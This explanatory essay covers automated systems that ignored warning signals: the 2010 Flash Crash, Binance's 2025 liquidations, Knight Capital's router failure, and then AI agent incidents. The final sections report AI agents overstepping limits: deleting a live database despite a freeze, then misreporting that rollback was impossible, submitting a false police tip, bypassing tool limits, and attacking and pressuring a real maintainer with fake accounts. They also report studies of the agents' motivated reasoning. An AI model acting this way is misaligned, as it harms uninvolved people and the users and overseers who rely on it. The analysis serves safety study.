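An example with invented round numbers shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. Investors who intend to keep their contracts are buying about 2,000 a minute, enough to absorb the program's sales.

Suppose high-frequency traders then start passing the same contracts among themselves, raising volume to 60,000 a minute. The program sells 5,400 in the next minute. Buyers who intend to hold the contracts still take only 2,000, so the other 3,400 go to traders who want to resell them quickly and will pay less for them. When those traders resell, volume rises further and the program sells even faster.

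The actual volumes followed a similar pattern. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), 73,880 E-mini contracts traded in the five minutes from 2:30 p.m. and 247,653 in the five minutes from 2:40. At 9% of volume, the program's target more than tripled in ten minutes, from about 6,600 contracts to about 22,300, while the buy orders that could absorb its sales were disappearing.

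High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth most intensely just before the halt. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Over the preceding minutes their share was closer to a third, so much of the extra volume came from other traders, and the feedback was weaker than in the invented example. Even so, Kyle, an economist who studied the trading records, concluded in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the surge in volume made the program sell faster and probably increased its effect on the price.

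### The signals the program did not use

Three things distinguished this surge in volume from ordinary heavy trading, but the program could have detected only two of them directly.

| Signal | Available to the program? | Effect on its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Falling price | Yes, the exchange published every trade | None |
| Disappearing buy orders | Yes, the exchange published orders at the ten nearest price levels | None, by the regulators' account |
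| Contracts changing hands without net buying | Only indirectly, because the exchange kept traders' identities secret | None |

The description of the exchange's public data comes from *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini's trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. The paper also cites a finding by the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders, which sell only at a stated price or better. The program therefore almost certainly received price data and used them to place individual orders. It did not use them to decide how fast to sell, much as the autothrottle on flight 1951 had access to a second height reading but never compared it with the first.

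The loss of buy orders was the more useful of the two signals because it came earlier. By 2:30 p.m. their value had fallen by 55% since the morning, which left the company's $4.1 billion order larger than all the buy orders waiting when the program started. The sale was still possible because new orders arrive constantly, but there was good reason to sell slowly. A rule that paused selling after a sharp price fall would have acted only after 2:41, when the program had already sold many of its contracts.

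Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014), in a paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, tested whether market data could give warning of a crash. Measures based on detailed order data predicted crashes best in a simulated market, and they also did best on a small set of real data from 6 May. But one real crash is not enough to establish how often these measures would give false alarms on ordinary days.

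Slower selling would very probably have softened the fall. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., net sellers among long-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts, while net buyers bought only about 50,000. The gap was about 30,000, and the program alone had sold about 35,000. Removing the program's sales would arithmetically close the gap, though other investors might have traded differently without them.

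The program's pace was not harmful in itself. After the halt, it sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. Buyers had returned by then, so volume was again a reasonable guide to how much the market could absorb.

### The five-second halt

Unlike the selling program, the exchange's software had a response to a shortage of buyers. Many traders place stop orders, which turn into sales when the price falls to a set level. If few buy orders are waiting, one sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. CME's "stop logic" pauses trading if stop orders would push the price outside a permitted range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini.

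At 2:45:28 p.m. the stop logic halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and the exchange then reopened the market with an auction. Buyers offered 1056.50 when it reopened, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1097, according to testimony from CME Group.

The timing suggests that the halt stopped the fall, and both the exchange and the regulators credited it. But Aldrich and colleagues proposed another possible cause of the recovery. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the same index, had been reaching the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders who had withdrawn because they distrusted the data may have returned once they could identify the stale prices.

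Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary and accepted that the halt may have been necessary for the recovery. The regulators did not consider data delays the primary cause of the crash. The halt is the better-supported explanation, because the E-mini reached its lowest price in the same second the halt began. The two causes came too close together to be separated completely using a single event.

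### Why pausing made the fall in individual shares worse

Many firms that made markets in individual shares had also programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. Around 2:45 p.m., many of these systems paused, and staff had to decide whether to resume trading. They considered whether the prices were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether their computers could cope with the volume. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about and their strategies could not handle.

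Unlike the selling program, these systems treated the situation as unusual. Testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee quotes the regulators' finding that reliable data were the firms' "number one concern" and argues that a firm is right to stop trading if its data may be faulty.

But a market maker that stops trading also withdraws its offers to buy. Some firms returned with lower offers or smaller quantities, and a significant number left altogether. Sell orders kept arriving, including stop orders from ordinary investors, and some could be matched only with "stub quotes", which are offers at absurd prices, such as one cent, that firms use to meet their obligation to quote a price when they don't want to trade. Accenture's shares, which had traded at about $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54 p.m., more than two minutes after the futures had started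 to recover.

Accenture also shows the weakness of pausing trading on only one exchange. The New York Stock Exchange had switched the share to a slower trading mode at 2:46:10, but brokers could send orders elsewhere. According to CME Group, the orders went to other exchanges that may have had fewer buyers. The E-mini traded in only one place, so its halt stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas in the share market many buyers left while sellers continued.

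The worst prices affected a small part of the market. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Regulators then introduced a rule that paused trading in a share across all US markets when its price moved 10% in five minutes.

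### The dispute over what caused the crash

The regulators blamed a combination of nervous markets, the selling program, and the reaction of high-frequency traders. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton summarized the finding as "no one culprit". Markets had been falling since morning on news about Greek government debt, and buyers were already scarce when the program started.

CME Group objected that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. It added that the seller, Waddell & Reed, accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. Waddell & Reed said it was one of about 250 firms active in the market, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

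CME's percentages have the same weakness as the program's rule: they are based on trading volume, which counts a contract every time high-frequency traders pass it back and forth. This makes any single seller look small. The program's sales equaled about two-fifths of long-term investors' net sales from 2:32 to 2:45 p.m. The program's one-minute lag also lowers its share of volume when volume is rising. In the invented example, it sells 1,800 contracts in the minute when 60,000 trade, or 3%. CME's point about the later sales is stronger because it rules out the simple explanation that fast selling must cause a crash.

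Kirilenko and colleagues had the best data on who was trading, because it identified the accounts behind every transaction. They found that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of the sell order. These traders could not have absorbed the order, and their own sales were too small to explain the crash. High-frequency traders slowed the fall at first by buying, then added to it by selling.

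Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency trading programs also kept to their usual pattern when prices fell, though this may have suited their owners, who wanted to avoid holding many contracts. The study broadly supports the regulators' account but is not independent of it, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

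In April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a futures trader, on US charges that included "spoofing", which farmdoc daily (2015) explains as placing orders to mislead others without intending to carry them out. Sarao was accused of placing large E-mini sell orders to suggest that heavy selling was coming. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC alleged that this had "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, but the plea does not establish how much the spoofing affected prices that afternoon.

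Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation with the E-mini's order data, recorded to the millisecond. In the hour before the crash, they found a large surplus of sell orders at prices well away from the market, which fits spoofing. But on the days they studied, such surpluses had little or no relationship with later price movements. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the large sale in an already unsettled market was enough to explain it. They could not rule out that some trading programs had reacted to those distant orders.

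The selling program set its pace by counting completed trades, and Sarao's spoof orders were not meant to trade, so they could have affected that pace only by changing how other people traded. The evidence therefore still points to the selling program as a major contributor, though the market might have fallen sharply without it. CME Group (2015) continued to maintain that the futures market had not caused the crash.

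### Binance and the crypto liquidations of October 2025

Prices, like volume, can stop meaning what designers expect. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices collapsed after news that the US trade war with China would continue. Traders lost a record $19 billion of positions built with borrowed money, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Part of the damage involved Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Its systems valued some customers' collateral at prices that had collapsed mainly on Binance.

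A trader who borrows on such an exchange must deposit collateral. If the collateral's value falls too low, the exchange automatically closes the trader's positions, which is called liquidation. Some Binance customers had deposited USDe, a token whose issuer, Ethena, intends it to be worth $1. Others had deposited WBETH or BNSOL, which represent reward-earning holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and solana.

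USDe briefly fell to about $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on Curve, another trading venue, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trader had deposited 10,000 USDe to support a position that required $8,000 of collateral. The tokens would be worth $10,000 at a dollar each but only $6,500 at Binance's price, so the system would liquidate the trader even though the tokens could still sell for nearly $10,000 elsewhere.

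An exchange's own price is usually a good measure of a token's value because traders buy wherever it is cheap and sell wherever it is expensive. That evening, the price became a less reliable measure. CoinDesk (2026) reported that, according to Binance, few people were trading these tokens and price differences between exchanges took longer than usual to close. Transfers between customers' accounts within Binance also slowed from 21:18 to 21:51 UTC, which may have made it harder to take advantage of the low prices.

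Prices on other exchanges showed that the situation was new, but it is less clear how much of that information Binance's system had. According to a summary of Binance's review published by the exchange MEXC, the calculation gave too much weight to Binance's own orders and too little to outside reference values. That wording suggests that the system had some outside information but gave the local price more weight. If so, this case meets the definition, and the signal was lost in the choice of how much to trust each source.

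One argument for using the local price is that an exchange will receive that price if it has to sell a customer's collateral immediately on its own market. But when the local price is far out of line, the exchange has reason to sell elsewhere or wait, if it can. Binance accepted responsibility for these liquidations and paid about $283 million to affected users. According to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses*, the payments also covered verified losses from delayed transfers and redemptions.

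Binance then announced another $300 million for users who had suffered forced liquidations and $100 million in loans, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). Bloomberg's later total of around $600 million probably combines the two sets of payments. CoinDesk reported more than $328 million in compensation, plus support programs.

The collateral error probably did not start the crash. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), a study of price data, dates the start of the crash to 20:50 UTC. According to Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures*, the market reached its lowest point at 21:20 to 21:21, the three tokens fell severely after 21:36, and about 75% of the day's liquidations happened before the tokens' fall. Outsiders cannot easily check that share because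 Binance no longer publishes its detailed liquidation records, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes.

*Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes how several other exchanges also ran out of insurance funds and closed profitable traders' positions to cover other traders' losses. Some critics still give Binance a larger role. Blockworks compared it to the epicentre of an earthquake, and the head of the rival exchange OKX blamed a Binance promotion that offered 12% a year on USDe, according to CoinGecko. The promotion may have encouraged people to hold USDe before the crash, but given the timing, Binance's collateral prices explain the later liquidations better than the initial fall.

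AMBCrypto reported that Binance has since made more use of prices from other exchanges, set tighter limits on how far its own prices may deviate, and strengthened its automatic trading halts. Outside prices would have protected USDe holders that evening because the token kept most of its value elsewhere. They would help less if buyers disappeared from several exchanges at once.

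## Knight Capital: warnings that could not stop the orders

On 1 August 2012, a server at the American trading firm Knight Capital kept buying and selling shares for customers whose orders it had already completed. The error lasted 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Warnings reached staff and several parts of the trading system, some before the market opened, but none led to anything that could stop the orders.

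Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Most public information about the incident comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's charges against the firm. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

### How an abandoned function came back into use

Knight sent many of its orders to the market through a router called SMARS. The router received a "parent" order, such as a customer's instruction to buy 1,000 shares, and sent out one or more "child" orders to fill it, depending on how many shares were available and where. It might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. To stop at 1,000, the router needed a running count of the shares it had bought.

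The fault built up over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. While in use, Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code. This disabled the count in Power Peg, and nobody retested it.
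3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. To mark these orders, the programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

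The same flag now activated the new code on seven servers and, on the eighth, Power Peg, which no longer had a working count.

*The Knight Capital Disaster*, a retelling based partly on insiders' accounts, describes Power Peg as a tool for market makers that renewed an order at the same price each time somebody traded against it. It was designed to repeat orders, so only the count limited it. The retelling attributes the missed server to an installation script that failed to connect to one machine but still reported success. If so, this was the first failure that should have produced a warning and didn't. The SEC's version is more reliable, because the retelling is second-hand and lists ten servers for the router, which doesn't match the SEC's number.

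### The morning of 1 August 2012

The SEC's order doesn't describe minute by minute what happened after the market opened, so some details come from other sources. The trading volumes in the table come from a New York Times analysis by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, and cover all stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. The time of the exchange's call comes from a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

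| Time (a.m., New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system starts sending staff emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled"; 97 go out before the market opens |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server begins sending repeated orders; senior staff see large positions building up |
| First minute of trading | Volume is 12% above the average of the previous seven days |
| Third minute | Volume is 116% above the average |
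| About 9:35 | Exchange officials call Knight, whose staff have difficulty locating the problem |
| Not known | Knight removes the new code from the seven correct servers, and the problem gets worse |
| 9:58 | Volume peaks at about six times the average |
| 10:15 | Volume is close to normal again |
| 10:41 | The exchange announces a review of trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 |

The 10:41 notice appears in International Business Times' *NYSE Trading In Technical Crash; Volume Explodes*. The 9:58 peak in volume would be consistent with Knight removing the new code shortly before then, but this is only a guess because volume had been climbing since the opening.

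The faulty code processed 212 small orders from retail investors. To fill them, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It averaged about 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares for each customer order, and made nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

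Knight first put its loss at $440 million. It later reported $461.1 million, according to Wagner (2012) in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*. This averages roughly $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. However, much of the loss came afterwards, when the firm had to sell shares whose prices its own buying had pushed up, according to Popper (2012) in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. At the average rate, stopping when the exchange called at 9:35 would have limited the loss to about $50 million, and probably less, because the extra trading was lighter in the first few minutes.

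The loss was larger than Knight's revenue for the previous quarter. Outside investors rescued the firm with $400 million, and Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that the crisis had threatened its ability to keep operating.

### Where each warning stopped

| Signal | Where it arrived | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 97 emails about Power Peg | A group of Knight staff | Staff generally did not read such messages |
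| Parent orders already complete | Another part of the order-handling system | That part did not pass the information to the router |
| Trades that matched no open order | An account with a $2 million limit | Knight had not linked the limit to the sending of orders |
| Growing positions | A monitoring screen | The screen had no alarms, displayed no limits and could not block orders |
| Knight's large share of trading in some stocks | Knight's own trade records, combined with published volumes | Knight had no procedure for halting the router when its activity was abnormal |

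The emails came first, and left almost an hour and a half to find the missed server. They resulted from other orders under the new program, which customers had sent for pre-market trading. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had included these messages in its monitoring. That is plausible, since they named the router and a function that nobody should have been using. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and a reader would have needed to know what Power Peg was. The SEC did not state how many such emails staff received on a normal morning, and if there were usually hundreds, another 97 would have been easy to miss.

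The record of completed orders was much stronger evidence. It was the information the router needed to stop, and Knight's system already held it, just as the correct height was already on board flight 1951. Acting on it required no judgement about whether the market was behaving strangely.

The account with the $2 million limit, called the 33 Account, temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Every share that Power Peg traded beyond a customer's order therefore went into this account. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account probably passed its limit within seconds of the opening. By the end, these positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit. An automatic block at $2 million would have made this a minor incident.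 Staff who saw the account growing could not quickly work out where the shares were coming from, because it mixed positions from several sources.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed the large positions on PMON, Knight's main tool for monitoring risk. Anyone watching PMON had to know each account's limit from memory. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures became less accurate as the problem grew. Better figures would not have been enough, since staff had already noticed the positions but could not stop the orders from PMON and had no written procedure for what to do next.

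Knight's share of trading was another sign. In 75 stocks, it accounted for more than 20% of the volume while the price moved more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved more than 10%. Knight handled a tenth of the whole market, so a fifth of the trading in one stock might not be remarkable, but more than half in dozens of stocks at once, minutes after a software change, was a clear sign that something was wrong.

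### Comparing the orders going out with the orders coming in

The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In the earlier example of an order for 1,000 shares, Power Peg sends an eleventh child order for another 100 after the router has already bought 1,000. A check at the router's exit would block this child order because it would bring the total to 1,100 shares, more than the customer asked for.

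This check would have worked even if nobody knew about Power Peg, the reused flag or the missed server. It would need to count shares rather than messages, because a router may have good reason to cancel a child order and send it somewhere else. It would also need to be separate from the code that creates the orders, because Power Peg once had its own count, which Knight accidentally disabled while changing something else.

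Such a check should also cause few false alarms. A car's software may reclassify a harmless object many times a day, but a router would not ordinarily buy far more shares than the customer ordered. Even a loose check that allowed twice the ordered amount would have caught the fault almost at once. It could also have blocked the affected orders and let the rest through.

Most of Knight's controls against erroneous orders applied before orders reached the router, when there were only 212 ordinary requests to examine. One control in the router kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not limit quantity or cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight automatically shut down certain trading strategies when they passed a limit on profit and loss, but the router had no control of this kind.

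### Why removing the new code made things worse

Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. According to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*, they looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause. At one point they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

Knight's staff restored the previous version of the router software, a standard response when something breaks just after an update. This usually works because the previous version ran without trouble, but Knight's old software had done so only because no orders carried the flag that activated Power Peg. Customers' orders continued to arrive with the flag set. If Knight spread these orders evenly across its servers, the rollback raised the share that triggered Power Peg from about one in eight to all of them.

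The staff thus also responded with a routine that did not fit the situation. They had received emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", which might have pointed them to the old code, but the SEC found that nobody used the emails to diagnose the problem. Switching off the router would have stopped the orders even without a diagnosis.

### Who could have switched the router off

Traders at other firms were surprised that nobody stopped the trading sooner. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that "even just a minute or two would have been surprising". Accounts differ on who ended the trading. *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes a decision at 10:15 to shut down trading for the day, while according to the report quoted by Slashdot, the exchange decided to shut Knight off after several calls. Either way, about 40 minutes had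 passed since the first call.

Staff may have hesitated because stopping the router would also have interrupted legitimate business. SMARS carried about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, and customers whose orders it delayed might have taken their business elsewhere. That would have cost Knight far less than the $10 million a minute it was losing. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, they had to decide whether to disrupt customers' trading before they could measure the loss from the malfunction.

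The exchanges could intervene to some extent, but mainly in individual stocks. Circuit breakers that regulators had introduced after the Flash Crash halted trading in at least six stocks, according to Financial Advisor's *Knight market making unit had technical issue in early swings*. Compliance Week's *There's always a silver lining, right?* reported that the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, credited such measures with limiting the damage. The halts protected other investors in those stocks, but the router kept trading the rest. By late September the four largest US stock exchanges were prepared to add switches that would cut off a firm whose trading exceeded a set limit, Markets Media reported.

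### Whether a software fault counts as an unforeseen situation

One could object that this was simply a software fault. The customers' orders were ordinary, and so was the market until Knight disturbed it. A technician missed a server, and on this view the remedy is to have a second person check.

The objection is right about how the trouble began. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted it. But the incident also includes the 45 minutes that followed, when the router was in a state that nobody at Knight had planned for. Its only response was to keep filling orders that were already complete, while the order-handling system held a record that contradicted what the router was doing. This situation satisfies all three conditions of the definition, for the same reason that the false altimeter reading on flight 1951 did.

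The reply is less convincing if "unforeseen" means that nobody could reasonably have expected the problem. A router that sends duplicate orders is easy to imagine, and since 2011 the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have controls against them. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its systems traded on test data. When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, its enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that firms must ask of every component "what would happen if the component malfunctions". Knight had not asked this about SMARS. The situation was unforeseen only in that Knight had not prepared a suitable response, and the firm was to blame for that.

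A software fault, like a faulty sensor, counts only if other information in the system contradicted it. The emails alone would make Knight a doubtful case, because they reported an error in obscure terms to people who did not normally read them. The record of completed orders makes the case much stronger, because the router could have used it directly to stop sending orders.

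## AI agents that acted on real systems as if nothing were unusual

At Knight Capital, one part of the system held the record of completed orders, but a different part needed it. An AI agent usually has its information in one text, which contains its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. A language model reads this text and writes the next action. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats. A warning in the text therefore reaches the part of the system that makes the decisions. In several incidents since 2025, agents had such warnings and still kept assuming something false about their setting, for example that a real person was part of an exercise.

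### The Replit database and the Gemini folder

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He described what he wanted, and the agent wrote and ran the code. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to a news story reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578*. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told it to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin had also declared a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to the live system.

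On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, Tom's Hardware reported. This wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent told him it could not undo the deletion, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article reposted on a Spanish university blog.

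The freeze was an explicit notice, but the agent may no longer have had it when it deleted the database, because agent software often shortens or drops the earlier text of a long session. The agent later admitted breaking the freeze, but this does not show that it still had the notice, because Lemkin's question had already mentioned the freeze. In screenshots Lemkin published, the agent also quoted the instruction to show changes first, which suggests that it still had at least that instruction.

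Following either instruction would have prevented the loss, because Lemkin could have refused the command before it ran. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence about the cause. Models generate such explanations after the event, and Lemkin said this agent had also made up reports and user data.

In the same month, Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs typed commands on the user's computer, destroyed files while Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying it out. Gupta had asked it to move some files into a new folder. According to his published reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success and began moving the files. When a Windows command moves a file to a folder that does not exist, the command can instead rename the file to the folder's name. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, and the agent noticed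 only when it looked for the files afterwards.

Listing the contents of the surrounding folder would have revealed the problem before the agent moved any files. It is unclear whether the failed command returned an error message. If it did, the agent ignored direct evidence that the command had not worked. If it returned nothing, the agent had no sign of trouble until the files were gone, and its mistake was not checking.

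### Claude on live websites

Lemkin and Gupta at least knew that their agents were working on real data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models that had acted on real websites while the company was testing or using them internally. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. In others it ran commands on a server through a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

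The tasks were ordinary. A summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection, none of which involved an attack. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

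The false murder tip came from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On 18 July 2026, its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was from a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude filled in the site's form to say it might have information about one of the killings.

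The website's subject, unsolved murders, was the sign that this situation was unusual. A practice form and a police form may look the same, but somebody may act on what a visitor submits to a page about unsolved murders. Claude completed and sent the form as it would any other. Leaving it unsent would have prevented the false tip while barely affecting the test.

The task is arguably more to blame than the model, since anyone who has an agent carry out invented tasks on random live pages should expect it to eventually reach a form with real consequences. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic accepted that clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It added that models also need to handle ambiguous tasks well, because people give them to agents every day. Clear limits may not be enough. Anderson reported a separate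 case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

Anthropic informed the Philadelphia police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the event. The tip had been marked as spam, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An error like this is hard to detect because it looks like a finished task from the agent's side, whereas Knight's unwanted shares showed up on a screen within minutes.

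Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins its models had committed during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension is to last until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures.

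### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

A more serious case happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave several models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

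In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by submitting malicious code to a public software project. It created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the exercise, to accept the code. AISI's *Incident Report* states that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what the agents had done. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

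Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. At first the Institute could not tell how far the model had recognised that they were real people, according to the Institute's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The Institute therefore replayed the incident.

When an agent's text grows too long, its software replaces the earlier part with a summary. In the experiment described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the researchers produced such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information to it. Each suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the evaluation, or that the model was on the real internet. In one set of runs, the model continued the task for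 up to 50 turns while another program simulated every response so that nothing reached the internet. In another set, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

The added information changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack, but not whether it attacked. With about four additions, it stated more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which had far more effect than the facts that justified it, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

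Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The replays also began in the middle of an attack the model had already planned, so they do not measure how often it would start one. To examine that, the Institute built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models other than Mythos 5 also attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise.

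### Three explanations

An agent that carries on as if nothing were unusual may have missed the signal. Or it may have noticed something odd and concluded that it was in a test, or recognized that the consequences were real and carried on anyway. Better attention to evidence would help in the first two cases but not in the third. The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Reasoning while the agent acts | Answer to a direct question | Effect of clear evidence that the target is real |
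|---|---|---|---|
| It did not notice | Does not mention the signal | May change once the question draws attention to the signal | The agent stops once the evidence is hard to overlook |
| It took the setting for a test | Calls the setting simulated | The setting is simulated | The agent stops |
| It noticed and carried on | Mentions possible harm, or passes over it | Real harm is possible | Little or none |

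The Institute's replay fits the third row best, because Mythos 5 attacked no matter how strong the evidence was. But its answers to direct questions don't prove that it was considering the danger while it acted, since a question about harm draws the model's attention to harm in a way that a summary full of technical notes does not. When models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In many of the other runs, the model may have had the information but not used it, like the autothrottle on flight 1951.

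When Mythos 5 did address the question, it often argued badly. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses such a tool would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have favored the opposite conclusion, so the pattern suggests that the model interpreted the evidence to fit the conclusion it needed in order to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning.

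### Experiments on what changes an agent's behaviour

Anthropic had found a similar pattern in September 2026, when it assessed four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, the company had said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

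In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Its reasoning described the results of its actions as part of a simulation 72% of the time, clearly treated them as real about 1% of the time, and did not address the question in the rest. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same results, one at a time and without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, so the model was able to recognise signals that it had mostly missed during its task.

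Anthropic paused the record of the task at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published, more than 1,300 actions later, it almost never did, although the evidence that its actions could affect real systems had grown stronger.

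Anthropic then altered the evidence, as the Institute later did. When the model was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real system led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. This supports the third explanation.

A further test suggests that the model was not wholly indifferent to real harm. When the latest result included an explicit line that the model was connected to a live machine on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the same route, and in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

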